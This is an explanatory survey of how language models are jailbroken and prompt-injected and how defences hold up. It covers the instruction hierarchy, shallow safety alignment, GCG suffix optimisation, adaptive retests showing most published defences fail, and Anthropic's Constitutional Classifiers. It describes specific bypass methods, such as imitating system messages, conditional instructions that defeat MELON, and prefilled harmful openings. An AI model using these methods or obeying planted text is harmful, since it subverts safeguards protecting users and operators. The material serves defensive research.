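# Securing large language models against manipulation into harmful tasks

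## How models are made to refuse, and how they are manipulated

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes a passage, assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on models of this kind. Their developers have trained these models further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse certain requests, such as those for help building weapons or breaking into computers.

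People still get models to do harmful things, in two main ways. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who finds what Anthropic (2026) calls "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards". In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in a web page, an email or other content, and the model follows them when it reads that content while working. Some jailbreaks yield a single answer, while a universal jailbreak is a reusable technique that gets a model to comply with most harmful requests in a domain. Such techniques exist even for the most advanced models, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026).

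Both problems became more serious once developers started to build agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can browse, send email or execute code. The model still only writes text, but some of that text is a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding software carries out. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security project OWASP, warns that a successful injection used to produce a bad answer but can now set off a chain of real actions.

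### One sequence of tokens

A chat model receives text from several sources. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, distinguishes four: the system message, in which the application's developer sets out general instructions, safety guidelines and the available tools; the user's messages; the model's own earlier replies; and tool outputs such as search results. Software joins these into one long sequence and inserts special tokens to mark where each kind of message begins and ends. The model processes these markers as input, like the rest of the text, so they affect which token it predicts next but do not stop a sentence in a search result from affecting it too.

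SQL injection is a similar weakness in older software, and engineers have largely fixed it. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and the database executes them. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the user's input to the database in a form it can never interpret as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no place for such a barrier. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model may well do so, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable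 deputy" and doubts that it can be repaired as ordinary confused deputies can.

What developers do instead is train the model to behave as if the barrier existed. Wallace and colleagues proposed an order of priority in which system messages outrank users and users outrank tool outputs, and they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of conflicts between them. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also from OpenAI, give the rule an exact form, with a separate rank for the application developer below the system message. Start with the set of all possible responses, $B_0$. Go down the ranks, and let $C_i$ be the set of responses that the instructions at rank $i$ allow. Then

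$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if this leaves at least one response,} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with all higher-ranked ones. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should speak Spanish if a user asks it to, but it should refuse to sell a car for a dollar.

Models learn the rule only approximately. After Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on it, the model's average score over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score against human red-teamers (people authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses) who adjusted their attacks as they went rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so roughly one attack in eight still worked. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) compared 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. On average, the models kept to the system message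 in 84.6% of cases where a user contradicted it, but kept to the user's task in only 69.6% of cases where text from a tool contradicted it. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the tool text every time, while an open-weight Qwen 3 model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter) resisted it in 5.4% of cases. The perfect score is less reassuring than it looks, because the tests came from fixed templates and nobody was adjusting them to beat Opus. Models also struggle when there are more ranks of instruction to keep apart. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested thirteen models on many ranks instead of two or three, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, resolved 42.7% of the conflicts correctly.

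In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer an explanation of why the rule is so hard to learn. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for different roles, then trained a simple classifier (a probe) to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening, where it correctly rated the model's own reasoning as 85% likely to be reasoning. The figure was 83% with every marker removed, and 85% again with the whole conversation wrongly marked as coming from the user. The rating therefore depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on the markers. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the probe showed least confusion about who was speaking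 and 70% where it showed most. That is a correlation, but they also tested style directly by rewriting one kind of attack text so that it kept its argument but no longer imitated a trusted role. Its success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

The labels are still useful, but *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points to the opposite danger. Training teaches models to give more weight to text under a privileged label, so an application that mistakenly puts such a label on outside content gives that content more weight too.

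### Safety training and the accounts of its failure

A developer first pretrains a model to predict text from an enormous and varied collection. The pretrained model will continue a harmful request as readily as any other text, so safety training then teaches it to refuse. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written examples, some of which decline harmful requests. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own responses, a scoring system grades them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Both methods change the model's probabilities so that the words that open a refusal become very likely after a harmful request. Many developers also add safeguard classifiers, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are separate detectors that flag or block harmful exchanges.

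*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave the first two of the three best-known explanations for why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. A model learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can set these objectives against each other, so that refusing would mean disobeying an innocent-looking instruction or producing a very improbable continuation. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers much that safety training does not, including odd encodings and unusual formats, so a model may understand a request in a form in which it never learned to refuse.

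They used both ideas to design attacks, and tested 30 methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo with 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' red-teaming. The most effective combination of attacks got on-topic answers from GPT-4 to 94% of the requests. Wording mattered in the way the theory predicts, since one simple attack worked on 25% of the requests but on none after the researchers inverted its rules. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the three models, was the safest in one respect because it could not read an encoding that GPT-4 had learned in pretraining and would answer in. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not solve the problem and might make it worse. They acknowledged that their evidence for the theory was indirect, because they could not look inside the commercial models or at their training data.

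The third explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions with one of two stock phrases. The version of the model without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but this fell to as little as 2.1% when they started its replies with a short refusal. A model that has learned only to start a refusal will therefore look almost as safe as a properly trained one.

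To see whether real models had taken this shortcut, they compared the trained and untrained versions token by token along a harmful answer. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they part:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Here $P(v)$ and $Q(v)$ are the probabilities that the safety-trained and the untrained model give to $v$ as the next token. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and small after that. Once a reply had begun without a refusal, the safety-trained model continued much as the untrained one would have. When the researchers supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%. Qi and colleagues called this shallow safety alignment and traced it to the training data, which has no examples of a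 model giving half of a dangerous answer and then refusing to continue. A model that always opens with a refusal is also never penalized for what it would have written otherwise.

These findings are about models from 2023 and 2024, and the attacks that circulated then mostly fail now. Ye and colleagues cite OpenAI's own figures, in which standard jailbreaks succeed at most 4% of the time against the GPT-5 family and three other OpenAI models. Their new attack, however, succeeded on 17% to 52% of harmful requests to the GPT-5 models and more than 80% of those to the other three. This is roughly what mismatched generalisation predicts if the newer models have learned to recognise the old attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) claims to confirm this directly by combining attack techniques that models had learned to resist one at a time. *The Struggle Between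 Continuation and Refusal* (2026) examines the mechanism behind competing objectives, and traces one family of jailbreaks in small open models to a conflict between continuing text coherently and refusing.

Qi and colleagues' account has had the most follow-up. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) both attribute the shallowness to the training signal, which concentrates on early tokens and barely affects later ones; the second derives this as a theorem. The weakness persists, and *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found that none of the recent open-weight models it tested was fully robust when someone else supplied the start of the reply.

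Repairs partly help. Qi and colleagues trained models on examples that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal, which made several attacks less effective. A different method, in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), cut the average success rate of attacks on the opening tokens from 49.6% to 21.7% across five models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) assumes that the model will decide early, and has it write out an assessment of the request first. There is no settled theory of why models are vulnerable. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two failure modes of 2023 a prominent hypothesis and describes the causes as insufficiently understood.

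### Who attacks whom

Wallace and colleagues count up to three parties in a typical product: the company that builds the application, its user, and whoever wrote the outside material the model reads. They also call it "direct" prompt injection when the user types the overriding text. Limiting the term to text from a third party is more useful for defence, because the user is then the victim and will usually cooperate.

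A user can also jailbreak an agent that has access to tools and get it to harm people outside the conversation. This case is worth listing separately because the agent can cause harm without anyone reading an answer and acting on it. AI Frontiers reports that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in offensive hacking.

| Arrangement | Attacker | Channel | Victim | What the defender can observe |
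|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak of a chat model | The user | The user's own messages | Whoever suffers from the use of the answer | The whole conversation and the account's history; nothing if the attacker runs an open-weight model at home |
| Prompt injection | A third party | Web pages, emails, files and other content the model reads | The user, or the organisation that runs the agent | The planted text and the tool calls that follow it, but rarely its author |
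| Agent turned against others | The user | The user's messages and the task set for the agent | The owners of the systems and accounts the agent reaches | The conversation and every tool call, each of which may look like ordinary work |

A provider can close the account of a persistent jailbreaker, but someone who attacks a model through a malicious email may never have opened an account. In EchoLeak, for example, an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data.

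### What an attack success rate measures

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of single attempts that succeed or the share of targets (such as harmful requests or tasks given to an agent) on which the attacker succeeds at least once within a stated number of attempts. The second is always at least as high as the first, and often much higher, so a figure that does not state the number of attempts is hard to interpret.

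If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a defence stops 99% of attempts, so that $p$ = 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts will succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. The probability passes one half at the 69th attempt. Such a defence is not much of an obstacle to an attacker who can automate the attempts.

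Real attempts are not independent, however, so the formula can give a figure that is too high or too low. Some attacks never work on some models, however often they are repeated. Wei and colleagues found that every role-play attack they tried failed on Claude v1.3 for all 32 requests, apparently because Anthropic had trained the model against that family of attacks. Suppose the 1% is an average over a hundred targets, and the attack always works on one of them and never on the other ninety-nine. A hundred attempts on a randomly chosen target would then succeed only 1% of the time, not 63%. This kind of variation between targets always makes the true figure lower than the formula's, because $1-(1-p)^k$ flattens out as $p$ rises.

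Attackers can learn from earlier attempts and change their methods. Guo and colleagues train an attacking model that proposes a message, receives a report on whether it worked and how the defender responded, and then revises it. Such an attacker's tenth attempt is better than its first. An attacker can also switch to a different method. Role-play failed on Claude v1.3, but for each of the 32 requests Wei and colleagues tested, at least one of their 28 attacks worked. An adaptive attack is one designed or adjusted to defeat a particular defence, and the success rate of a fixed list of old prompts is a poor guide to how often such an attack will work.

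Whether a model refuses also depends partly on chance, because models normally pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. The same prompt can draw a refusal one time and an answer the next. Kumari, in *Explained* (2026), relays Microsoft's warning that a prompt that fails once may work when repeated or modified. The shallow-alignment account offers a reason, since each new sample is another chance for the response to open with something other than a refusal. But repeated attempts leave traces. David C expects that attackers will have to refine their attacks, and recommends that defenders log failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack early. Defenders can also limit repetition by closing an attacker's account after a few attempts.

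### False refusals

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Reports of a defence's attack success rate should therefore include its false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model or a classifier blocks.

Training can produce this useless kind of safety. Guo and colleagues warn that a model learning to protect passwords may pick up the shortcut of refusing whenever a password appears, so they included harmless requests that look forbidden and counted a refusal as a failure. The score on their own test of false refusals improved from 0.79 to 1.00, but the trained model's win rate in ordinary chat against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%. Claude v1.3, the model that resisted every role-play attack, also refused a harmless control question when it was presented as role-play. Defences against prompt injection can create a similar problem.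 Wallace and colleagues point out that a model could prevent injections by never following an instruction from a lower rank, but this would greatly reduce its ability to follow instructions at all.

Because harmful requests are rare, even a filter with a low error rate can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches every harmful request but wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it blocks 100 harmful ones and about 5,000 harmless ones. Loosening the filter lets some attacks through, and the formula for repeated attempts then applies to those. *FORTRESS* (2025) measures both kinds of error by pairing each of 500 adversarial prompts, on matters such as weapons and terrorism, with a harmless counterpart. It found that leading models balance the two errors quite differently.

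Better detection would ease the trade-off for most requests, but it helps less with dual-use requests, which can serve a defender or researcher as well as an attacker. Someone who asks a model to find flaws in code may want to fix them or exploit them, and the wording can be identical in both cases. According to SecurityBrief UK (2026), Anthropic wants its Claude Fable 5 model to support benign work such as malware reverse engineering and incident response, but the model's wider "safety margin" can block harmless prompts when the classifiers cannot clearly identify a request as safe.

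## Published defences retested against attackers who adapt

Researchers who propose a defence against jailbreaks or prompt injections usually test it on a fixed list of attacks that worked on older models, or briefly run a standard attack program against it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences. The fourteen researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, universities and smaller companies, and their paper is in the 2026 programme of USENIX Security, a computer-security conference.

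### An older lesson from image classifiers

The case for adaptive testing comes from research on image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after small changes to it. In the 2010s, many researchers proposed defences against these altered pictures, called adversarial examples, and others repeatedly broke the defences with variants of simple, familiar attacks. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten detection methods in a single paper. The defences had done well in their inventors' tests because the attacks used there were not adapted to them. Once an attacker adapted to a defence, a program that needed little computation could break it. The program followed the gradient, which measures how much each small change to the input would alter the output, and found working attacks more reliably than any human.

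Andy Zou and colleagues brought this approach to language models in 2023 with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. Given a harmful request $x$, the program looks for a string of extra tokens, the suffix $s$, that makes an agreeable opening $y$ (such as "Sure, here is") as likely as possible:

$$s^* = \arg\max_s P(y \mid x, s)$$

The attack starts from filler tokens. At each step it uses the gradient to guess which replacements would make the model more likely to begin by agreeing, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. The finished suffix usually looks like gibberish. It works because a model that has begun to agree tends to continue, a weakness that Qi and colleagues later measured.

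Computing a gradient requires the model's parameters, so attackers can run GCG directly only on open-weight models. But Zou and colleagues reported that one suffix could work for many requests and could transfer to models other than the one they had found it on. Later results on transfer are mixed. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, moved suffixes from a small open model to Qwen3-8B, and the suffixes drew harmful answers to 15% of requests. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found that injections optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5.

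GCG is also slow. The original version takes 500 steps, with 512 queries at each, to find a 20-token suffix. It is also no longer the best automatic method. When Hofer and colleagues attacked an agent running on Qwen3-4B, GCG hijacked it in 24.1% of cases, compared with 45.2% when another language model wrote and revised the injections. Nasr and colleagues think that researchers reused old prompts because they had no reliable automatic attack that took little compute, and so tested language-model defences less strictly than others had tested image classifiers ten years earlier.

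### Four families of defence

Prompting defences add text to the prompt and leave the model unchanged. Spotlighting separates trusted text from the rest with special delimiters. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside content, in case the model is no longer following it. RPO, which targets jailbreaks, automatically searches for a prompt that blocks known attacks.

Training defences show the model simulated attacks and teach it not to comply. Circuit Breakers does this for jailbreaks, and StruQ and Meta-SecAlign do it for prompt injections. In the recipe of Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, each training example $x$ is an ordinary instruction with some data, and the data contains a second, unrelated instruction. The good response $y_w$ answers the real instruction and the bad response $y_l$ answers the planted one. Training then minimises

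$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ those of the original model, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The quantity falls as the model shifts probability from the bad response to the good one. The planted instructions are simple ones, so the method relies on the model to generalise from them to cleverer attacks.

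Filtering defences are classifiers that screen a model's inputs or outputs. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are small classifiers that their developers trained on harmless text and known attacks. Google's Model Armor is a proprietary service of the same kind. The study did not include Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

The last family of defences relies on a check hidden from the attacker. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret key and asks it to repeat the key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has presumably hijacked it. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call was probably prompted by what the tools returned rather than by the user.

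Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any outside content. The structure of these designs would make attacks fail in most of the scenarios they tested, though they add that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks. Five of the fourteen researchers also helped design CaMeL.

### The attack loop

The study used four types of attack, all versions of the same loop. In each round, the attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them by how the defended system responds, selects the most promising and updates the method or the pool of candidates.

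The gradient-based version was GCG, which the researchers tried only against RPO because they consider GCG unreliable. In the reinforcement-learning version, they trained an attacking model that revises its text after each response, like the one Guo and colleagues used. Their model started without any safety training and had five attempts in each session. They gave it the methods section of the paper that described the defence.

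For the search version, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro read some earlier attempts, along with their scores and the victim's responses, and write new ones. A second model graded each result from 1 to 10, because a plain success or failure would not have shown whether the attempts were getting closer. The program kept the best attempts in separate pools to keep the search from narrowing to one idea too early, and stopped after 800 queries.

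The human version was an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Competitors wrote an injection, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and revised their text.

An attacker may find a way to raise the score without the attack succeeding. For example, when the model attacking StruQ repeated a string many times, the target became likely to echo it. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the attacks by hand.

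### What the retest found

The researchers tested most of the prompt-injection defences on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles email, calendars, travel bookings and workplace chat that contain planted instructions meant to divert it. They tested the jailbreak defences on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that near-zero attack success rates had been reported for Spotlighting, StruQ and PromptGuard on fixed benchmarks.

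In the table, figures marked "claimed" come from the original work. The other fixed-attack figures are the success rates of AgentDojo's standard injection when Nasr and colleagues ran it against Gemini 2.5 Pro with the defence in place. The adaptive figures beside them are for the same model.

| Defence | Family | Success of fixed or earlier attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
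| None (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | – | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Near zero (claimed) | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | 2% (claimed) | 96% |
| Protect AI detector | Filtering | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filtering | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filtering | 0% | 71% |
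| Model Armor | Filtering | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Near zero missed (claimed) | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Hidden check | 0% | 89% |

The benchmarks and models differ, so the defences cannot be ranked from this table. Some of them hardly worked even against the fixed attack. Spotlighting, for example, lowered the attack's success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro only from 30% to 28%.

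AgentDojo's standard injection never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, but the search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios. This is the best evidence against fixed tests, because the first result alone would have made the model seem immune.

The researchers noticed no wholly new strategy among the successful attacks. Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request, failed when the injection presented the attacker's task as something the agent had to do before it could help the user. Attacks on the training defences mostly imitated system messages, exploiting the role confusion that Ye and colleagues later measured. Filters missed injections that read like routine office notes, and a filter strict enough to catch those would block many real notes too. Conditional instructions defeated MELON by telling the agent to behave innocently if its task was to write a summary.

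As a group, people did better than the automated search. At least one competitor succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the competitors because it sets many people's attempts against a single run of a program. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

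### What a broken defence is still worth

Nasr and colleagues set out to test whether each defence could fail, rather than how hard it was to make it fail. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and argue that a defence is not really secure if a cluster of ordinary hardware can overcome it in a day. One success by such an attacker is enough to refute a claim of robustness. But the defence may still be useful against real attackers, who may have less money, less information and fewer attempts. The researchers acknowledge that filters can stop unsophisticated attacks.

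The size of the budget is a weak objection because the search rarely needed all 800 queries it was allowed per scenario. In the scenarios where it succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries was 13 with no defence and between 14 and 46 with one, few enough to try by hand in an afternoon. Still, some defences did increase the number of queries needed. The median was 14 against Llama 3.3 70B and 37 against Meta-SecAlign, which is the same model with the extra training. Nasr and colleagues describe Meta-SecAlign as providing "essentially no protection", which is fair for a patient attacker but ignores this difference.

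A better objection is that the attackers in these tests had access that real attackers often lack. The search received the detectors' confidence scores, which a real service has no reason to reveal. The reinforcement-learning attacks used the probability that the model assigned to the attacker's chosen text, which many commercial services also hide. Knowing the defence's design helped too. With Llama 3.3 70B, the success rate against MELON was 76% when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when it knew everything. Someone who sends a malicious email to a stranger's assistant usually cannot see what the assistant did with it, but can open an account with the same product and practise there. Hofer and colleagues found that injections optimised on one set of tasks also worked on tasks the attacker had not seen, provided the model was the same.

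The competition recorded the share of all submissions that succeeded, which is a rough guide to the risk from an attacker who gets only one attempt. In the one scenario that tested MELON, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, and 0.4% succeeded with MELON in place, so MELON gives real protection against a single blind email. If attempts were independent, the attacker's chance of at least one success would pass one half at the 6th attempt without MELON and at the 173rd with it. Spotlighting showed no such benefit. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without it and 43.7% with it. These figures are only suggestive, because each comparison comes from one scenario and the competitors varied widely in skill.

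#### Cost and detection

In older branches of security, engineers rate a system by its work factor, the effort needed to break it, and a defender tries to make that effort exceed the value of what an attacker would gain. For language models, Ehghaghi and colleagues propose counting the arithmetic operations an attack uses before it succeeds on half of a set of harmful requests. Raising the size of Qwen 2.5 from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters multiplied the operations GCG needed by about 20, but multiplied those needed by ready-made disguises, taken from Wei and colleagues' 2023 work, by only 2.8. An attacker can choose whichever method needs fewer operations.

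A run of GCG over 200 requests took only 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly one to three minutes per request. These were small open models and the attacks stopped after ten steps, so the result does not show how much computing time an attack on a large commercial model would take. But it does not support the idea that the work factor is already high.

Repeated attempts also risk detection, so *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes counting calls to the victim model. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives rival attacks equal numbers of queries for a similar reason. Detection helps more against attacks that need many calls. Fourteen calls give an operator little evidence, but the operator might well notice the 110 that the search typically needed against GPT-5 Mini behind MELON.

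#### Adding layers

Defenders also reply that nobody should rely on a single defence. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) accepts that adaptive attacks break individual defences, and cites a study by Zhan and colleagues in which attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against each of eight defences for agents. The paper argues for combining detectors that work on unrelated principles, because an attacker must then evade all of them with the same text. Chen and colleagues likewise present Meta-SecAlign as one defence to combine with filters and limits on what an agent may do.

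Nasr and colleagues are sceptical of stacking more filters, and their data allow a partial test of that view because they also tried each external defence on top of Meta-SecAlign. With MELON, the search succeeded in 95% of scenarios on ordinary Llama 3.3 70B and 84% on Meta-SecAlign, but the median number of queries rose from 13 to 77. With PIGuard, success went from 61% to 64% and the median from 45 to 93. Adding Meta-SecAlign to the other external defences had a similar effect, changing the eventual success rate little but multiplying the number of queries by two to six. A second layer is therefore most useful when the defender is watching for repeated attempts.

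Defensive layers also reduce performance on legitimate tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks on its own, but only 39% with either PIGuard or the Protect AI detector in place. PIGuard's 71% attack success rate was the lowest in the table, but it is less impressive because an agent that completes about half as many tasks also gives attackers fewer openings.

### Retests and new defences in 2026

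Later studies have found smaller gaps between fixed and adaptive tests. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on Qwen3-4B and took the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive attack against each. Averaged across the defences, the fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time and the adaptive ones 41.8%. It is unclear from the 41.8% rate alone whether these defences are better than the earlier ones or the attackers were worse.

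*RAISED* (2026) proposes a training defence and, unusually, claims robustness only against fixed injections. The paper also tested an adaptive attack program, but against most of the defended models the program never succeeded, which left it no successes to build on. The paper does not count this in the defence's favour, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness." Chen and colleagues are less strict about evidence. They show that Meta-SecAlign resists adaptive GCG attacks better than its predecessor does, but GCG is the method that Nasr and colleagues trust least, so this result does not counter the 96% success rate that Nasr and colleagues' search achieved. Chen and colleagues do call their work only an initial step.

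Defenders can improve on training with simple attacks by training against an attacker that keeps learning. Nasr and colleagues note that this was the only kind of adversarial training that gave image classifiers meaningful robustness, and then only against the kinds of attack used in training. OpenAI has similarly trained an automated attacker to harden its browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas. *CoER* (2026) applies the idea to a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. After training both sides, *CoER* froze the defender and continued training only the attacker, which at its best succeeded in 7 of 1,187 cases, or 0.59%. This is a much harder test than a fixed list of attacks, but the attacker was trained alongside this defender and may share its blind spots. A search or a human competition of the kind that Nasr and colleagues ran would be a better test.

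Defences outside the model have held up better so far. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defended configurations against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets in more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that depended on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each reply before delivery, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. However, the task suited a filter because the secret was known in advance, so a program could search for it. Filtering an agent's harmful actions is harder because nobody can list them all in advance.

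Progent comes closer to the general problem, because it checks every tool call against written rules before the call takes effect. Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe tested it on AgentDojo with an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B. Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they designed to get past it did no better, at 2.6%. They stress that this was one handmade attack on one weak model, and that an optimised attack might still succeed. There is some reason to expect such rules to hold up better than a detector, because an attacker who disguises the text still has to cause harm through a call that the rules permit.

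Attackers have improved as well. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind, replaced the single model searching for attacks with sixteen agents that work in pairs, share notes and see one another's best attempts. The agents had up to 320 queries for each of 100 scenarios. They tried to make the victim model call a specific tool unrelated to the user's request, such as one that records someone's blood pressure when the user had asked for a tutoring session. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each resisted in 1% of scenarios. Argon resisted most often, in 66%.

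The result for Argon depended heavily on the attacker. It resisted weaker Gemini models in every scenario when they had 150 queries, but resisted in 87% of scenarios when Argon itself was the attacker with the same number of queries. A developer who tested it only with older models would therefore have overestimated its resistance.

These figures do not directly measure harm. Kurakin and colleagues chose mostly harmless tool calls to test whether a model obeys planted text, and a model that would record a blood pressure reading might still refuse to send out someone's passwords. They also switched off Google's defences outside the model. In a smaller test with those defences on, a swarm running on GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios and succeeded in 6 of them within 25 queries. In the main test, the same Gemini model resisted the attacks in only 1% of scenarios, but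 the attacker was stronger, the budget was larger and the scenarios were different, so comparing the two results does not show how much the outer defences helped.

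## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Nasr and colleagues' retest left out Constitutional Classifiers, the filters Anthropic uses to try to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs much less computing power. Both teams paid outsiders to attack the filters for well over a thousand hours.

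The classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, techniques that work on nearly every question and in effect turn Claude into a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues reason that someone without scientific training who wanted to make such a weapon would need detailed answers to many separate questions, and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one. A jailbreak that worked only once would therefore not help that person much.

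### Written rules and the filters trained on them

The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary language, of the kinds of content to block and the kinds to allow. For chemical weapons, blocked content includes how to purify restricted chemicals, and allowed content includes explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medicines. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, gives the simpler example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Sharma and colleagues found the list of allowed content essential for keeping false refusals down.

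A language model without safety training then writes requests and replies for every category on both lists. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. The model also generates new attacks from descriptions of existing ones. These examples and harmless requests written by contractors form a large labelled dataset. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate the examples again.

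Sharma and colleagues use this material to train two more language models as classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's message and learns to block harmful requests. It also learns to block attempts to agree on a code with Claude, because a coded reply might look innocent to anyone who had not seen the key.

The output classifier reads Claude's reply, and it cannot wait for the end, because users see the text as the model produces it. After each token it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. Once an estimate passes a threshold, the software cuts the reply off, so what matters is the highest estimate so far:

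$$m_t = \max_{\tau \le t} \sigma(z_\tau)$$

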